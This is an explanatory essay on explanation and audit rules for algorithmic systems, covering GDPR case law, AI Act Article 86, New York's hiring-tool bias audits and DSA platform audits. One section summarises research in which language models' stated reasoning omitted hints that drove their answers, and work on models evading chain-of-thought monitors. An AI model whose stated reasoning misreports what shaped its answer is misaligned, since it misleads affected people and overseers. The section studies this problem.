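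An explanation can mislead even when it involves no mathematics. TikTok gives users short reasons why a video appeared in their feed. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reports that TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. The figure appears to come from a case study of TikTok, *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024). It may no longer describe the app, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that audits of TikTok were hard to reproduce and that their findings soon went out of date.

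The sentence about comments is short, personal and easy to understand, so users would rate it well in a survey about the clarity of explanations. But it was false every time those accounts received it. A user who wanted fewer such videos might decide to stop commenting, even though she had never commented. Solarova and colleagues point out that this creates a circular problem for auditors, who may be using information supplied by a platform to check that platform's compliance, including with its duty to disclose its recommender's "main parameters". An auditor can avoid this problem by setting up accounts herself, because she then knows exactly what they have done.

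### What a refused customer must be told

The European Union has largely settled who an explanation is for, at least when a company makes a significant decision about someone by purely automated means. Its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), some scholars took this to mean only a very limited right to be informed, while others saw a full right to explanation. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71 of its preamble.

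The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, addressed the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet, which rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score, which suggested that her credit was very good.

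An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. CK then had to get the ruling enforced, and the Viennese court handling her request asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet should hand over. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

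The Court of Justice of the EU decided that the company must give CK a concise, intelligible and easily accessible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The expert's list would instead suit an engineer who wanted to recalculate the score. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough, and the complexity of the system is no excuse. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used and, as the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds, how it used them.

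The Court based this result on the purpose of the information, which is to help people use their GDPR rights to give their point of view on an automated decision and contest it. They can't do either effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. This is the contestability reading, and the Court called the result "a genuine right to an explanation".

The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer how much different data would have changed the result. The auditor's two-sentence letter about the missed payment does this, and it worked well with her volunteers. But this kind of explanation has the same ambiguity as the Shapley values. Suppose f = x1 and x2 always equals x1. If the company changes x2 alone, the output stays the same, but any real person with a different x2 would also have a different x1, and so a different result. The company has to decide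 whether the other inputs change too when it changes one, and it should tell the customer what it decided.

The words "actually applied" matter as much as "concise". Dun & Bradstreet's account of equal weighting was easy to follow, but it didn't seem to match the assessment that had lost CK her contract. The Court held that if the two results differed, the company would have to explain why. So the explanation must describe the system accurately and be clear to the customer. CK can judge whether she understands it, but she is poorly placed to check its accuracy, so somebody with access to the system has to do that for her.

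Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, or other people's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer gets. A national law can't decide the outcome in advance, so the Court ruled out applying an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

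This arrangement eases the conflict between the two readings, because the formula can go to the authority while the customer gets reasons she can use. It helps external auditors less, because the ruling sends disputed secrets only to authorities and courts. An auditor the company has hired still sees only what her contract or some other law allows.

A customer could get everything the Court requires and still have a legitimate grievance. If a lender told her truthfully and clearly that it had refused her because of her surname, she would understand the decision, but it would still be indefensible. For similar reasons, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that the law needs justifiable AI more than explainable AI.

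### Article 86 and its uncertain start

The AI Act contains its own right to explanation, in Article 86. The GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 covers decisions an organisation takes "on the basis of" an AI system's output, which can include decisions by a human official. The system must be high-risk and fall under the Act's Annex III, which lists uses in areas such as employment, education and essential services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

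As of December 2026, it is unclear whether anybody can use this right yet. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave the right's starting date as 2 August 2026, when most of the Act was due to apply. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but it did not postpone Article 86. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page, *Article 86*, shows the article's text unchanged as of 27 July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that provisions without a date of their own still apply from 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, the right therefore already exists.

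The Article 86 right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, and FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed rules include the ones that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk before December 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly says that the practical reach of Article 86 follows the high-risk timetable. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that this list is already public. Companies seem likely to follow the later date, but a court could accept the applicant's argument.

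Article 86 may also not cover older systems. Under the amended Act, the rules apply to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private lender that leaves its old scoring model unchanged might argue in 2028 that Article 86 still doesn't cover the model.

Even where the right clearly applies, the phrase "main elements of the decision" is vague. A lender might write that its scoring system contributed to the decision and that the main elements were income and payment history. Many refused applicants could receive the same letter. BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, argues in its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation should tell people enough to recognise a possible breach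 of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of effective human oversight, so that they can complain to an authority. It asks the EU for guidelines that spell this out.

BEUC bases its case on the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. The argument from purpose applies well to Article 86, since a right to complain is of little use to people who cannot tell whether they have grounds to complain. The argument from wording is weaker. BEUC says that both laws use the phrase "meaningful information", but Article 86 grants a right to "meaningful explanations", and only of the system's role and the decision's main elements. That wording does not easily extend to the quality of the training data. The two rights will also rarely overlap, because Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the explanation.

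### Whether stated reasoning explains an answer

Language models seem to avoid this problem, because many of them write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If a lender used one to assess applications, each refusal would come with a specific argument in plain language. That looks close to ideal on the contestability reading. On the technical reading, the chain is just more output, and it explains the answer only if the answer depended on it. Researchers call a chain faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer.

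In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, very probably because of the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so the detail in an explanation doesn't indicate that it is honest.

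Planted hints are artificial, but the problem also occurs without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then swapped the two and asked again. Sometimes a model answered yes to both questions and gave a plausible argument each time. This was fairly common in one small model, GPT-4o mini, and very rare in the best model they tested.

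There is also evidence on the other side. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) points out that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps. In those tasks the chain is part of the calculation, and models had trouble hiding what they were doing. A model can follow a professor's hint without writing anything down, so the tests with hints probably show reasoning at its least faithful. This suggests that the lender should trust a long calculation of income and debts more than a remark that an applicant "seems unreliable", which could have come from anything in the file, including the name.

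All three studies used models that are now old, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones. The auditor can test the lender's own model instead. Suppose she takes 500 refused applications whose stated reasons concern only income and debt, and runs each one several times to make sure the refusal is stable. She then changes only the applicant's name, and 40 of the refusals (8%) reliably turn into approvals. In those 40 cases, the name affected the decision but was missing from the stated reasons. The applicants would have received a clear letter about their income and debts, and would have contested those reasons without knowing that their name had mattered.

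## Fairness measures that conflict, and a hiring law that chose one

An auditor who changes the names on loan applications is checking whether a system treats otherwise identical applicants differently. Most fairness audits instead compare a system's results between groups, such as men and women. The arithmetic is simple, but there are several calculations an auditor could do, and they can give opposite answers about whether the same system is fair.

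Take a tool that decides which job applicants advance to an interview. Four measures matter here:

- The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool advances.
- Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of the advanced applicants who are qualified.
- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the qualified applicants whom the tool advances.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the unqualified applicants whom the tool advances.

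### A hiring tool with two correct reports

In an invented case, 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and the tool produces these results.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Advanced by the tool | 500 | 200 |
| Advanced and qualified | 350 | 140 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| Precision | 70% | 70% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% |
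| False positive rate | 30% (150 of 500) | 7.5% (60 of 800) |

The company reports that its tool is equally accurate for both groups. In each group, 70% of the applicants the tool advances are qualified, and the tool advances 70% of the qualified applicants.

The external auditor reports disparate impact, the American legal term for a practice that looks neutral but puts one group at a substantial disadvantage. She divides group B's selection rate by group A's and gets an impact ratio of 0.40. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many US workplace discrimination laws, calls this four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", but 0.40 is only half the threshold.

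Both reports are correct. But "equally accurate" is itself open to interpretation, because accuracy can also mean the share of all applicants the tool sorted correctly. On that measure, the tool scores 70% for group A and 88% for group B, which has far more unqualified applicants to turn down. The false positive rates also differ, with an unqualified applicant from group A four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B.

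The company could raise the impact ratio to 0.8 only by making one of its equal figures unequal. If it advanced 400 people from group B instead of 200, precision there would fall to 50% at best, because only 200 people in that group are qualified. If it instead advanced only 250 people from group A, at most half of that group's qualified applicants would get an interview, compared with 70% in group B.

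Each measure has merit. Interviews cost money, so an employer has reason to care about precision. A qualified applicant has more reason to care about the true positive rate, which is her chance of being recognised. The selection rate is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on who counts as qualified, so it appeals to anyone who distrusts the company's definition.

That distrust may be justified. If the company counts people as qualified only when they have done the job before, and employers used to keep group B out of that job, then a tool with equal precision will perpetuate that exclusion. A well-known health-care algorithm had a similar flaw because it used past spending as a measure of illness. But if the company's definition of "qualified" is sound, the low impact ratio reflects a real difference in qualifications, which may come from schools or earlier jobs rather than the tool.

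### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The false positive rates in the example had to differ once the other figures were set. To see why, suppose a group has N applicants and a share p of them are qualified.

1. The group has pN qualified applicants and (1 − p)N unqualified ones.
2. The tool advances TPR × pN of the qualified applicants.
3. For each qualified applicant it advances, it also advances (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones. With a precision of 70%, that is 30/70, or three unqualified people for every seven qualified.
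4. So it advances TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified applicants. Dividing this by all (1 − p)N unqualified applicants gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A, p is 0.5 and the formula gives 1 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.30. For group B, p is 0.2 and the formula gives 0.25 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.075. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the whole difference comes from p.

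Steps 2 and 3 also give the selection rate, which is p × TPR/PPV. If precision and the true positive rate are equal across groups, the impact ratio is one group's p divided by the other's, here 0.2/0.5 = 0.40. Even a perfect tool, which advanced every qualified applicant and nobody else, would select 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so the auditor would still report 0.40.

### The COMPAS dispute

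The first prominent public dispute of this kind began in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. The reporters checked which of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, were charged with a new crime over the next two years. Among those who were not, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk.

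Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating meant much the same for Black and white defendants. Among defendants with that rating, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants faced a new charge. Northpointe was comparing precision, while ProPublica had compared false positive rates. Across all defendants in the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants faced a new charge, so p differed between the groups. Similar precision therefore went with very different false positive rates.

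Researchers soon showed that the conflict was not peculiar to COMPAS. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova derived the formula above in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*. She concluded that when p differs between groups, an imperfect tool with equal precision cannot also have equal false positive and true positive rates. (There is an exception for a tool that never makes a false positive, since its rate is then zero for everyone.)

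Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions. The score should be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend. People who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups reoffend at the same rate. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those two situations is close to true.

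Neither proof shows which measure fairness requires. Both take p as given, and in Broward County p was based on new charges, not new crimes. If the police watched Black neighbourhoods more closely, some of the difference in p would reflect policing. ProPublica and Northpointe could therefore have accepted both proofs and still disagreed.

### New York's impact ratio

New York City chose the selection rate. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool. No jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to Wright, Muenster and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024).

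The council asked only for an assessment of "disparate impact" by sex, race and ethnicity. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) then wrote rules that turned this into a formula. Auditors divide each category's selection rate by the rate for the most selected category. They do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The DCWP began enforcing the law in July 2023.

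This measure is practical because an employer can count whom it selected. It usually can't calculate a true positive rate, because it never finds out how the people it rejected would have done the job. But the formula ignores qualifications. Under the law, the company in the invented case would have to publish its 0.40 and would get no credit for its two figures of 70%.

In the worked example in New York City's rules, the tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, a ratio of 0.979, and every racial group has a ratio of at least 0.84. Only one of the example's 23 ratios is below 0.8. Native American women have a ratio of 0.789 because the tool selects 7 of 17, and if it selected one more, their ratio would be 0.90. An auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data if she explains why and still publishes the group's numbers. These 17 women are 0.7% of the applicants,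 so an auditor could omit their ratio.

For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each category that scored above the median of all applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview. Employers often set their own cutoffs, and Gerchick and colleagues criticise the audits for relying on measures that do not represent how employers use the tools.

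### Choices the formula leaves open

The law fixes the indicator but leaves open other steps between the principle and the verdict. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors still have to decide how they get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. More fundamentally, employers decide whether the law covers their tool at all.

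The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the DCWP's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score 50% of the weight, an interview 30% and a CV 20% needs an audit. If it keeps the same software but changes the weights to 40%, 40% and 20%, the score no longer outweighs the interview, and the employer can conclude that it needs no audit.

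This definition was controversial before it took effect. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed 46 public comments on the draft rules. Civil society groups often wanted the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, which they thought would let employers exempt themselves. The city kept the test, as industry commenters wanted.

Employers and auditors are also fairly free to choose the data. Auditors must normally use records of real candidates, but several employers can pool their records, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer may restrict the data to a region or period, but the audit should explain why. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data. The DCWP has not defined statistical significance or set standards for test data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used a random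 number generator to produce the scores of fake applicants, which makes the resulting ratios almost useless for evaluating the tool.

Automating the calculations does not remove these difficulties. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software their auditing firm built for this law. They still list data requirements, data reliability and the impact ratio among the areas that need attention.

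Auditors can read even the formula in different ways. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose a tool selects 50% of one group, 40% of a second, and 60% of a third that makes up 1% of applicants. The second group's ratio is 0.67 if the third group is the comparison, but it rises to 0.80 if the auditor leaves the third group out, and is then no longer below the four-fifths threshold.

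The law also sets no pass mark. According to the DCWP's official FAQ, the law requires no particular action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer with a ratio of 0.40 can publish it and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

### What employers published

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as if they were looking for a job. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, only 14 had an audit report.

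The researchers could not conclude that the rest had broken the law. An employer without a published audit might use no such tool, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that its tool wasn't covered, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

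Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8, but this may partly reflect which employers chose to publish. Auditors in the companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A lawyer could well have advised them not to publish. Wright and colleagues calculate that breaking the law costs an employer at most $547,500 a year in fines, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

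Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier figure than it seems to, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53%. The city's own example would be included because it has a ratio below 0.8.

Missing data makes these ratios less certain. Suppose a tool advances 50 of the 100 applicants known to be women, and another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If those 50 were all women, the selection rate for women could be anything from 33% to 67%, depending on how many of them advanced. Of the audits, 83% reported that some applicants' race or sex was missing. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all applicants with missing data belonged to whichever group they were examining, an assumption they acknowledge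 is extreme, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they instead spread these applicants across groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure was 28%.

### What auditors experienced

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most auditors liked the aim of the law but did not think it worked well. Several said its definition of a covered tool was too open to interpretation. For many, the first problem was a client asking whether an audit was worth paying for.

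Getting the data was often harder than doing the calculations. The law places duties on employers, but the companies that sell the tools often hold the data, and some resisted releasing it. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Another interviewee described a client that had no data on gender and assumed a 50/50 split, because that is roughly the split in the US population. City rules forbid employers from inferring applicants' sex or race, but auditors said the practice continued, often using names.

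One auditor said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditors said they would not do this themselves, but they have an incentive to, since clients pay for the audits and want a ratio above 0.8. Nine interviewees described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target they had to address to satisfy clients, even though the law does not contain it.

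The auditors also disagreed about what makes an auditor independent. The rules exclude anyone who helped develop or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. Some interviewees thought they could also advise a client on reducing bias. Others thought that giving advice would end their independence, and a few refused to call themselves auditors for that reason. Some employers had the audit done by another department of their own company, which they considered independent, although the rules appear to exclude the employer's own staff.

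### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how the DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review found enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the DCWP.

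The DCWP had also checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who performed them, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. They write for DCI, a consulting firm that performs these bias audits and so has an interest in how the city judges them. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so all of them had at least tried to comply.

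The gap could mean that the two offices read the law differently, or that the DCWP did not look closely enough. Neither account divides the 17 between these causes, but most of what they report about the DCWP's procedure suggests weak checking. Its staff did not use their own Enforcement Workbook when judging possible violations, and did not consult the city's technology office, although the DCWP had acknowledged its limited technical expertise. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, infer from the gap that the DCWP's review criteria did not cover everything the law requires.

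The DCWP's reply supports the same conclusion. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better reviews of bias audits and more technical help. It would probably have defended its own reading of the law if it had thought the state auditors were misreading it. But it maintained that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and said it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited.

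Different readings could still account for some of the 17. Reviewers can't reasonably disagree about whether a selection rate is missing, but they can disagree about whether auditors who advise their clients are independent and about what counts as "statistically significant" data. The 17 also remain potential problems, because the DCWP declined to investigate them all fully. To separate the causes, both offices could review the 32 companies again using the same written checklist, as in the criterion audit that *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) applies to this law. If the gap closed, weak checking would be the more likely explanation. Any remaining disagreements would probably be about what the checklist items mean.

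### Changes in 2026

Enforcement in New York may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the DCWP has more money and staff, and that Sam Levine, who became commissioner early in the year, has brought an enforcement-minded approach from the Federal Trade Commission. But the DCWP enforces many other laws, so more staff may not mean more reviews of bias audits. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees.

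Local Law 144 has no list of racial and sex categories of its own and uses the ones that employers must report to the EEOC every year. In July the Trump administration was seeking to abolish that reporting requirement, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). If the administration succeeds, an employer could argue that no categories are "required to be reported" any longer, so an auditor has nothing to calculate. A court might well answer that the city meant the categories as they stood when it passed the law. The city could avoid the argument by writing its own list.

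The four-fifths rule may also lose its official backing. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, which appear to be the guidelines that contain the rule. Rescinding them would not repeal the laws against discrimination, and New York's formula would still produce a ratio. But New York's law sets no passing ratio, and 0.8 has served as an informal one. Without that benchmark, employers and auditors would have more room to disagree about whether 0.75 is acceptable.

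Other states are regulating hiring tools without copying New York's audits. According to Cunningham and Witt, a Connecticut law due to take effect in October 2027 requires employers to tell people about these tools but not to audit them for bias. Courts there may consider evidence that an employer tested for bias. Illinois has gone further. Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation there to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in employment decisions, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. Illinois also bans using zip codes as a stand-in for race and other protected characteristics. Cunningham and Witt mention no required formula for measuring a discriminatory effect in Illinois. An employer there with the invented hiring tool could cite its two figures of 70%, and a rejected applicant the 0.40.

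## Who defines the terms in audits of online platforms

New York City fixed the formula for its bias audits but let employers decide whether the law covered their tools. By contrast, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes it fairly clear which large online platforms need an audit, but leaves many of its terms for the platforms to define.

Article 37 of the DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether they comply with the DSA, and to publish the report. The auditor's conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The first reports came out in late 2024 and the second round a year later.

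Several duties concern recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos that each user sees. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, explains what Articles 27 and 38 require of platforms:

- They must describe the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in "plain and intelligible language". This includes the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.
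- They must let users select and change their preferred system at any time, through an option that is "directly and easily accessible".
- They must offer at least one system that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what somebody will like.

Article 25 also bans interface designs that deceive users or impair their ability to decide freely.

The duty to describe the main parameters is about explainability, and it raises the usual question of whom the explanation is for. The duties on choice and design are about autonomy. If a platform offered a feed without profiling but made it so tiresome to find or keep that hardly anyone used it, an auditor would have to decide whether users really had a choice.

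### From the company's benchmark to the auditor's criterion

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how auditors must do this work. The company's definitions enter at the start:

1. Before the audit begins, the platform gives the auditor its benchmarks, which are its own definitions or targets for meeting each duty.
2. The auditor defines the audit criteria "on the basis of" this information.
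3. The auditor tests the platform against the criteria and reaches a conclusion on each duty.
4. If the platform complies according to its own benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about them, the conclusion should be "positive with comments".

The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reports that Facebook's benchmark for "frequently" starts at seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. Someone who posted illegal content six times every year would never reach it. An auditor can check precisely whether Facebook acts at seven violations. If she thinks three are already frequent, she can say so in a comment, but the conclusion will normally still be positive.

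Auditors have more freedom than this suggests. Under the regulation, they must choose their methods without influence from the platform, and some duties may need "contextual interpretations by the auditing organisation". Even for a positive conclusion with comments, the platform must have complied with the duty itself. An auditor who thought a threshold of seven was lenient enough to defeat the duty could therefore fail Facebook. But the recital that protects auditors' methods from influence also bases their criteria on the platform's benchmarks, so a cautious auditor has good textual support for not challenging those benchmarks.

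EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, was cautious about interpreting the law when it audited Facebook and Instagram for their owner, Meta. The DSA requires auditors to attach their contract to the report, so outsiders can read the terms. Holznagel quotes a clause stating that EY would not provide "opinions of legal interpretation". In its report, EY made Meta responsible for "making interpretations, defining ambiguous terms". Chapman quotes EY's acknowledgement that many of the DSA's duties were incomplete without Meta's own legal judgements, benchmarks or definitions.

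Holznagel found that EY copied the text of the DSA into the Facebook report as its criteria and added Meta's definitions where they existed. He could not find any place where EY interpreted a term itself or explained why Meta's definition was inadequate. According to Meta (2024), a team of more than 40 people spent over 20,000 hours supporting the audit.

The audit report that the accounting firm BDO wrote and X (2025) published leaves even more to the company, making X responsible for determining which DSA duties apply to it.

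### Four companies define the same phrases

Chapman compared the definitions in the first round of reports. He quotes Facebook's definition for only one of the three phrases below.

| Company | "Main parameters" | "Plain and intelligible language" | "Directly and easily accessible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | "Broad categories of signals" | Written for a general audience with varying technical skills | Redacted |
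| Pinterest | Those "most significant in determining" recommendations | No acronyms or complex technical terms | First shown in a pop-up, and reachable with one click |
| Snap | "Primary factors determining output" | Straightforward words that are easy to understand | Available to all users |
| Facebook | – | – | "Intuitive, reliable, and easy-to-find entry-points" |

YouTube and X left "main parameters" undefined.

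An app might offer every user a feed without profiling but put the option three menus deep in the settings. The option would meet Snap's definition of "directly and easily accessible", because all users have it, but not Pinterest's, because reaching it takes more than one click. Under Facebook's definition, the result would depend on what the auditor considers easy to find.

The definitions of "main parameters" could matter just as much. Suppose watching a video to the end affects a user's feed twenty times as much as liking it. A platform that only has to list broad categories could truthfully say that the feed depends on "how you interact with videos". A user who wanted different videos would not learn that she should stop watching the current ones to the end. Snap's and Pinterest's definitions seem to require the platform to mention watch time. The DSA arguably does too, since it requires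 platforms to give the reasons for the parameters' relative importance. A platform could therefore satisfy its own definition and still not comply with the DSA.

The definitions of "plain and intelligible language" require different evidence. An auditor could apply Pinterest's definition by searching the text for acronyms and jargon. To apply Snap's properly, she would have to ask readers what they understood. TikTok's definition refers to the audience the text was written for, but a company can write for a general audience without that audience understanding the text.

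Chapman accepts that some variety is useful while the law is new, because platforms and auditors can learn which approaches work. But he wants common definitions of these three phrases, because nobody can compare the results without them.

### Whether an auditor may interpret the law

Technology companies asked for limits on how far auditors could interpret the law before the first audits began. *Feedback on the Digital Services Act's Draft Delegated Regulation* (2023), from the industry association CCIA Europe, argued that professional standards let auditors assess compliance with the law but not give legal advice. It warned that audit reports would be inconsistent if auditors interpreted the law differently. CCIA Europe also feared that auditors faced with vague duties would turn the work down, or be so strict that hardly any platform could pass. It wanted the regulation to state that nobody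 could ask auditors to interpret the law. It proposed that the first audits cover only yes-or-no duties, and that auditors add the others as regulators and courts clarified them.

Holznagel replies that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the DSA. Auditors can't check how a platform treats people who "frequently" post illegal content without deciding what "frequently" means. If they accept the platform's definition, they only check whether the platform follows its own reading of the law. He thinks auditors may borrow a platform's metrics but not its interpretation of the law. He concedes that auditors would sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, but considers this an advantage because several attempts at a difficult question can help people reach a consensus.

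Holznagel is right on the main point. An auditor who writes "we took 'frequently' to mean three times a year" has disclosed her criterion, which is different from advising a client on how to comply with the law. CCIA Europe's proposal to leave undefined duties out of the early audits was at least consistent, because readers could have seen that nobody had checked those duties. In the Facebook audit, EY included such duties and relied on Meta's definitions. Financial auditors also start from a company's own judgements, but they check those judgements against accounting standards that the company didn't write.

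It is reasonable to worry that auditors will define terms inconsistently, but the companies' definitions are inconsistent too. Auditors can also reduce the problem by publishing their criteria. FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, used readability tests to decide whether X's terms and conditions were clear and intelligible, and it named the benchmark it applied so that readers can challenge the choice of test.

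### One firm and two meanings of "reasonable certainty"

Solarova and colleagues compared four first-round reports, three by EY (on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram) and one by KPMG (on TikTok). All four followed ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard. One of the duties the researchers examined is Article 28(2), which forbids platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" are minors.

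In the Meta audits, "reasonable certainty" referred to the age that users gave. For YouTube, EY said it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that the platform distinguishes minors from adults using various data sources, but EY gave no figures. A 13-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult at Meta, whereas YouTube's other data might reveal her age. EY audited both companies under the same article in the same year, so the difference most likely came from the companies.

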